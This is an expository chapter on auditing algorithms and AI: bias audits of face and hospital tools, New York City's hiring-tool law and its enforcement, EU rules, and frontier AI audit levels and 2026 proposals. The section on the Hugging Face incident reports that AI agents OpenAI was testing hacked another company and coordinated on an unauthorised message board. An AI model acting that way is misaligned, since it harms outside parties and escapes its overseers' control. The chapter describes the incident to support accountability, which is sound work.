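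After finishing their analysis of the hospital risk score, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's maker, which repeated the study on its own national data on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers worked with the company without pay and hoped that it would include the improvement in a future version, but it had not done so by the time of the paper.

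Neither team could force anyone to act. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ could have ignored the results, and Amazon and Kairos had no obligation to fix a problem found in their competitors' products. The maker of the hospital software could have refused to repeat the study, and its cooperation benefited only one product. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate financial risk, had evaluated the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could only hope that other makers would follow this company's example, and they admitted that their experience with it might not be typical.

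Greater accuracy also does little for someone who objects to a company analysing her face at all. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that accountability should include consent and a way to seek redress, but their audit did not deal with either.

Later research suggests that few auditors can count on this kind of success. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who worked on AI audits. Many of the tools were for measuring a system's performance, but far fewer were for discovering harms, communicating results or campaigning for changes. Auditors also struggled to get reliable data. Ojewale and colleagues note that some early outside audits, including those of face recognition, led to changes in the systems, while others failed to hold anyone accountable.

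Neither audit is a reliable guide to how the companies' products perform in 2026, because the face classifiers date from 2017 and 2018 and the hospital records from 2013 to 2015. An outsider could check whether a face classifier still on sale makes the same mistakes by sending it new portraits. To recheck the hospital score, researchers would again need a hospital willing to share its patients' records.

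## Audits required by law: New York City's rule for hiring tools

The researchers who audited the face classifiers and the hospital score could not compel any company to take part or respond. New York City tried to solve this problem with Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, before any other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

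### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, category or recommendation about a person, and they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law excludes spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

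The department's rules, which it adopted in 2023 after two drafts, narrow the definition. The computer must have worked out for itself at least some of the inputs or how much weight to give them. If a manager writes a rule that rejects anyone without a driving licence, the filter that applies it is therefore outside the law. The employer must also use the output in one of three ways:

- as the only factor in the decision
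- as one of several criteria, with more weight than any other
- to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

An employer who gives equal weight to the software's score and a recruiter's rating therefore does not need an audit, even if the score determines the outcome in many cases.

The law covers early screening as well as the final decision, but only for people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. Software that searches a bank of résumés and picks people to invite to apply is exempt, although it can exclude people before they have a chance to apply. The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city.

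### The auditor and the data

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a significant financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The rules allow the employer or the vendor to choose and pay the auditor, so these "independent" audits are usually second-party audits. The rules include none of the changes from the Gujarat pollution trial, such as assigning auditors at random or having someone else repeat their measurements.

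Auditors normally work with historical data, the records of how the tool has scored or selected real applicants. Several employers can pool their records and share one audit. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling makes audits cheaper, but a tool that works badly at one small company may look fine in the combined figures.

If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any standard for test data. It prohibits auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex. This avoids one source of error but leaves out everyone who did not state their race or sex, and the published summary has to include the number of people left out.

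*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, uses the law as a case study and points out that it leaves much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence. An auditor could meet the minimum requirements with a table of applicants and outcomes, without examining the software.

### The impact ratio

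The main calculation is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women or Asian men. The combinations matter because broader averages can hide a problem, as they did in the audit of face classifiers.

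Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants from three groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Impact ratio if the auditor leaves out group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 385 | 154 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 60% | 1.00 | not calculated |

Group B's ratio is 0.67 because its 40% selection rate is two-thirds of group C's 60%. But group C has only 15 people. If the tool had selected seven of them instead of nine, group C's rate would have been 47%. Group A would then have had the highest rate, and group B's ratio would have risen to 0.80 with no change in how the tool treated groups A and B.

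The rules let the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Group C makes up 1.5%, so the auditor can choose whether group B's published ratio is 0.67 or 0.80. If the auditor leaves group C out, the summary must still give its numbers and the reason for the exclusion, so a careful reader could redo the calculation.

The difference between these two figures matters because US federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a standard known as the "four-fifths rule". New York took its calculation from the same guidelines but did not adopt the threshold.

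New York City's worked example has the same weakness. Native American women are the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selects seven of the 17 women in this group, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

With larger groups, the impact ratio is an easy way to spot differences in outcomes that deserve investigation. It doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good employees, since a program that picked applicants at random would tend to have ratios close to 1.00 for every large group. A low ratio also doesn't show whether the software treated people unfairly or the groups differed in relevant qualifications. The required calculations don't cover age or disability.

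For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This method has a further gap, because it doesn't measure how far above the median people score. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00 for both groups. It stays at 1.00 even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

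Some people who carry out these audits also see problems with the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to help employers comply. They advise other governments to reconsider the impact ratio, the choice of demographic groups and the reliability of the data before copying New York's law.

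### Publication without a pass mark

Before using a tool, the employer must publish on its website the date of the latest audit and a summary of the results. The summary includes the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. The employer must also publish the date it started using the tool, and keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

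Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and must tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's jobs page is enough, so someone who applies through another website may never see it. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation, such as an adjustment for a disability. The law firm briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but the rules don't require employers to offer an alternative process.

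The law sets no minimum impact ratio. According to the department's 2023 guidance, the law does not require employers to act on the results, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool. The department checks only for the audit, the publication and the notices, and refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

A bad result can still matter under other laws. In December 2025, New York State amended its Human Rights Law to expressly recognise claims of disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer whose tool has this effect would have to show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would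 serve the same purpose. President Trump, by contrast, told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such claims low priority.

A published ratio could therefore help a rejected applicant bring a case. It also gives an employer with a poor result a reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law never applied to it.

### Few audits and an unknown number of breaches

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices about automated tools from 13 (about 3%).

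These figures are not compliance rates, because an employer with no audit on its website is not necessarily breaking the law. It may not use any such software, or it may give the software's score no more weight than other criteria, in which case the law does not apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and do not have to publish or explain that decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

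Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the high ratios. A company that saw a low ratio before publication could drop the tool, or change how it used the score and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the fairness of hiring software in general.

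*NYC AI Audit Law*, from the Cybersecurity Law Report, describes a smaller search with a similar result. Journalists looked for audits from the city's 20 largest employers and from companies that auditors listed as clients, and found surprisingly few.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The department has powers that students lack, so it could in principle find out which silent employers were breaking the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, concluded that the department had enforced the law ineffectively between July 2023 and June 2025.

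Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the findings in detail, though their consultancy sells help with such audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few, and it did not look into why. One reason may be that complaining was hard. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and DLA Piper reports that 75% never reached the department. The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

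The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies published the results. The department had an agreement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it did not consult the office when judging possible violations, and did not use its own workbook for such investigations.

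The Comptroller's 17 findings are potential violations that nobody has proved in a legal proceeding. The 32 companies were also unusual because they had posted audits. Their names came from publications by Cornell University, where some of the *Null Compliance* researchers worked, and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither review examined employers that had posted no audits, which may well have more potential violations than those that had tried to comply.

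In response, the department argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it only had the resources for a system based mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, because the department had barely looked for such evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, use the technology office's expertise, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes interview companies or ask for demonstrations of their tools.

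It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller cannot overrule it on these points.

### New York in 2026

The department has since gained a more assertive leader and more staff. Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, describes his first ten months. In September he announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The mayor also plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450.

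In the autumn the department published a policy statement warning companies against harmful uses of algorithms on consumers and workers. On 20 October it proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming the technology they used. The City Council held a hearing on AI the same month. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy relies on enforcing existing laws. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

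These changes partly address the department's complaint about resources, but it isn't clear that the new staff will spend much time on hiring tools. The department's largest case of the year was a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its treatment of delivery workers. The settlement requires DoorDash to set up a system for workers to send details of their trips directly to the department, so that the new division can spot violations. Collecting similar data from job applicants would address the problem of employers that stay silent much better than waiting for calls to 311.

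### Faults of design and faults of enforcement

Better administration could fix some of these problems without a change in the law. The department could answer complaints, examine published audits competently, follow up the Comptroller's leads and fine more employers. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for a year could therefore cost an employer almost $550,000, with further penalties for missing notices. Fines that large are serious for many employers, but they deter few if the department rarely imposes them.

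Even if the department caught every violation, the law would have other faults. Employers could avoid it by giving a score slightly less weight, and those with very low impact ratios could keep using their tools. The required audit would cover only one aspect of fairness. The law also makes the employer responsible for complying, although the vendor built the tool and often holds the data from all its customers.

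The reliance on complaints is also partly a design fault. Applicants usually learn that an employer uses such a tool from the required notice, so if the employer illegally gives no notice, applicants have little reason to suspect anything. Yet the department asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type. Its review also covered only companies that had published audits, so an employer was more likely to be scrutinized if it published a flawed audit than if it published nothing.

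A better law could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to rank or screen applicants, even if it believes the software is exempt. The department could then check a random sample of those declarations and investigate employers that did not file one. Employers would have some extra paperwork, but far less than an audit requires. Setting a pass mark is harder. A strict limit on the impact ratio would penalise employers for chance results in small groups, and might encourage them to adjust scores by race, which raises its own legal problems. The law could instead require employers with a low ratio to investigate the cause and explain why the tool is still justified.

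Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit but sets no standard for the results. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect and requires them to notify employees, but does not require a bias audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices. It allows evidence of anti-bias testing to be considered in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

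### Audits and self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits that are much broader than New York's. Article 37 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must pay for the audits. The audits cover their duties under the act on matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The platform must give auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. Auditors can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

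Unlike in New York, the auditor reaches a verdict, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the verdict is positive without comments, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will make them or justifies not doing so. The European Commission can also investigate and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

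Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024, with large accounting and consulting firms doing most of the audits. Many of the reports contained negative conclusions about particular duties, so auditors paid by the platforms were willing to report at least some failures. But some auditors reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which left gaps on several of the most disputed questions. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act. That investigation began in 2023, before any of these audits existed, so the fine is evidence of the regulator's power more than of the audits' usefulness.

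The EU's AI Act regulates hiring software more directly. It classes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk and requires their providers to meet standards on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these standards. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself, with no outside auditor. Some biometric systems and products such as medical devices may need an assessment by an outside body.

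A provider can also argue that its system is not high-risk because it does only a minor or preparatory task. The provider must document its reasons, and it cannot use this exception for systems that profile people, as software that ranks applicants typically does. Employers and vendors therefore have less room to opt out quietly than they do under New York's rule, where coverage depends on how much weight a score receives.

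The EU postponed its high-risk rules for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well self-assessment works under the act. National authorities will be able to demand a provider's documents and order corrections, which New York's department cannot do merely because a tool has a poor impact ratio. But a provider that assesses its own system has the same conflict of interest as any first-party auditor, and an authority that waits for complaints could miss the provider's mistakes, much as New York's department missed mistakes under its own rule.

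## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

New York employers must have certain hiring software audited every year, but no American law yet in force requires the same of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. These frontier AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is at most a year behind the best. Outsiders have tested such models for several years, mostly by agreement with the developers. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked the computers of governments, banks and private companies, and politicians began to propose much stricter checks.

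### What outside evaluators do now

The evaluators include nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They mostly test what a model can do, such as whether it can write code that breaks into a computer. Increasingly, they also test what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives people. In some cases, British and American government institutes found safety problems in new models, and the developers fixed them before release.

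Brundage and colleagues reviewed these practices as of December 2025 and concluded that none yet amounted to "frontier AI auditing" as they define it. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published. Developers' system cards often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Most tests were one-off, although developers frequently change their systems after release. Few evaluators looked at how a company makes its safety decisions. Evaluators also relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

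Even a careful test of one model can give the wrong impression of a company. A developer has many models, and the riskiest may be an internal one with wider permissions than the public product. A small change, such as a looser filter or a new tool, can make last month's result obsolete. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when a program splits the task into many innocent-looking steps. A company might also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

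Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Many of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. Their account of current weaknesses is still credible, because much of it criticises their own field.

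### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a finding, not how safe a company is. An audit at a high level could show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor tests one system through an interface that lets software send requests to the model. The auditor can try several versions, turn safety filters on and off, and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company also provides an organisation chart, some internal documents and interviews with key staff. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, including those about how it trained the model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit could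 miss abilities that only a skilled tester can draw out, training runs the company didn't mention, and anything it deliberately hid.

AAL-2, or moderate assurance, relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. The auditor can see part of the main systems' inner workings, along with samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, reports of past incidents and the files behind release decisions. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This should catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. An auditor could conclude, for example, that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying, so a sophisticated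 fraud could succeed.

At AAL-3, or high assurance, a lead auditor works with the company for several years, has full access to every model, and may examine any system or decision. Software monitors the company's models and computing power continuously, and someone other than the company must pay for the audit. The auditor could then conclude that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That conclusion depends on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

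AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for situations where a company or government might take every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, rely on logs that reveal any tampering, and take apart sample chips to check that nobody has altered them. They should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. A completely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat them.

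| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

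The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that major investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

### Why access to outputs is not enough

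In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue on technical grounds that auditors need deeper access. An auditor with black-box access, who can only query the model, has to guess which inputs might make it fail, because nobody can try them all. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures much more efficiently.

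An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability may remain. If a short round of fine-tuning brings it back, a thief who stole the weights could do the same. Casper and his co-authors also want auditors to have the access to test the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, a black-box tester may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. If the filter blocked it, the model may be unsafe wherever the company uses it without one.

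They argue that auditors also need "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests. With the training data, for instance, an auditor can check whether the model had already seen the test questions. In the audit of the hospital risk score, this kind of information was more useful than the model's internals would have been.

Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could examine a model without taking a copy, through a special interface or on the company's premises, with legal penalties for leaks. Companies already accept similar arrangements during mergers, when a separate team reviews a rival's confidential files in a secure "clean room". Working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined has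 tested software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, these trials covered only small systems that customers do not use.

Outputs alone can prove that a fault exists, as the audit of face classifiers showed, but they are much weaker evidence that a fault does not exist. Safety audits of frontier AI are often meant to establish that a model can't do something dangerous. Casper and colleagues base their argument on a review of technical research, which shows what auditors could do with more access but doesn't measure how many more problems they would find in practice.

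### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026).

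The investigators studied the agents' actions, their written reasoning and the messages they exchanged on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but only OpenAI's records could show how the agents organised it. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions, because it may not fully reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

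Six days was too short to fully investigate the cause. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR later described what a full investigation should cover. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, such as a training run that had rewarded this kind of behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would fix it. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

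The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could remove information from the report, although the investigators said that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement on this. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the tokens the investigation used, worth about $400,000. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. By comparison, the US agency that investigates air accidents can demand records and does not need an airline's permission to publish its findings.

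The investigation is hard to place on the AAL scale. It was shorter than an AAL-1 audit, but the investigators saw internal records that an AAL-1 auditor might never see. They also had no stated standard for judging OpenAI, so their work was closer to fact-finding than to an audit. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike METR, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over records.

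### The American rules and proposals of 2026

American politicians responded to AI risks in very different ways in 2026. Of the measures below, only the Illinois measure is a law that will require developers to undergo an audit.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who conducts it | From when | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Binding |
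| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organisations that the state has approved | Approval criteria due by May 2027 | Binding on organisations that seek approval |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Binding on auditors |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | An external auditor hired by each company | End of December 2026 | Voluntary |
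| FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI developers | Outside evaluators placed inside the companies | Only if Congress passes it | Proposed federal law |

In *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, Tam describes the Illinois audits as annual compliance checks. They start in 2028, which is a long wait in an industry where a model can be out of date within months. A narrow compliance audit could also have the weakness Michael Power described, where the auditor confirms that a company followed its procedures but doesn't find out whether they work.

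California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, neither law requires developers to have an audit. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone in California who sells or conducts audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must register first. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the company within the past year. Reports must describe the audit's limitations and how to correct any deficiencies. The state can deregister auditors who break these rules and refer their cases to the attorney general.

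SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organisation", or IVO. To qualify, an auditor must satisfy the state that it knows how to assess AI risks. It must then report every year on its methods and funding. Developers have some reason to hire an IVO, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case and might help the developer's defence. This could also give a company a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

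Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register of auditors.

The White House accord has the earliest deadline but the weakest legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continuing a policy of self-regulation. The companies met officials again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim"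 to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These will be second-party audits because each company hires its own auditor. Companies that miss a deadline will face no legal penalty.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

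### California's plan for compulsory oversight

Newsom's order also asked a group of experts how California should strengthen its laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and he released it two days later. Its proposals go much further than SB 813. The state would set minimum safety standards for AI companies, and independent organisations would check compliance throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These organisations would need a licence and would turn the standards into specific tests. They would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI could redact the report,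 a weakness this proposal would avoid.

The plan would also let officials order a company to shut down a model, a power that audits often lack. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of the current 15 days. They would also have to show in advance that they could shut down their models.

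None of this was law in early December. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California is better placed to act than Congress, where supporters would need enough votes to override a presidential veto. He is campaigning for the plan but warns that companies could challenge it in court.

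The report covers only catastrophic risks. California law defines a catastrophe as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The definition leaves out harms such as discrimination by hiring software and welfare models. Some of the report's authors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risks would make it easier to test for other harms later. The auditors' skills and secure facilities may help, but an expert in cyberattacks does not necessarily know how to measure discrimination.

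Some researchers favour a more gradual approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) considers how to implement SB 53, a 2025 California law that lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them publish these and report serious incidents. Officials can then check the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while acting too late could leave society exposed. They expect the evidence gathered under SB 53 to inform better rules, though they accept that California will need a stronger system of outside assessment.

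### Should the state license private auditors?

Much of the American debate is about whether governments should audit AI companies themselves or license private organisations to do it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an influential case for licensing in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete by developing better or cheaper methods, and the government checks their work and can withdraw their licences.

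Andrew Freedman, who co-founded Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, also supports licensed private organisations. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that using private auditors avoids concentrating all power over AI in the state. Brundage and colleagues still want public authorities to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Some supporters of the idea have a stake in it. Clark's company would be subject to these audits, and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the California report.

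Supporters often compare AI auditors to accounting firms, as the Transparency Coalition does in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Scholl, a critic of licensing private auditors, compares them to credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate mortgage investments the banks wanted to sell. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and the agencies gave their highest grades to many investments that later collapsed. The American government had officially recognised the main agencies and required some investors to rely on their ratings, which increased demand for the ratings without making them accurate.

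The comparison is a strong objection to any scheme in which companies choose among licensed auditors. Competition improves the auditors' methods only if customers want a strict audit, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may prefer a lenient one. Bad AI audits might be even harder to detect than bad mortgage ratings, which investors eventually discovered. If catastrophes are rare, a careless AI auditor could go unnoticed for years. However, Hadfield and Clark's scheme relies on the government to check results and withdraw licences, rather than leaving quality to the market. Scholl's objection is strongest if the government fails to do this.

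Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has also raised concerns about auditors' conflicts of interest. Her law addresses some of them, such as auditors reviewing their own work, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing and paying its auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters).

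Staff also move between the companies and the organisations that study or regulate them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write *Trust but Verify* at the Carnegie Endowment before he joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the same report and co-wrote the Brundage paper, now works at OpenAI. Another of the report's writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. However, nothing suggests that any of these people acted improperly, and such moves spread scarce expertise in a small field.

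A separate objection is that auditors may lack reliable tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, notes that it is very hard to design AI tests that measure what they are supposed to. An honest, independent and licensed auditor can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion. Government auditors face the same problem, so it is a reason to invest in better tests and to be modest about what any audit proves.

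### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be overseen by a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's proposed licences would give the state a similar power. The Gujarat pollution trial suggests that such a body should repeat some of the auditors' tests as well as read their reports.

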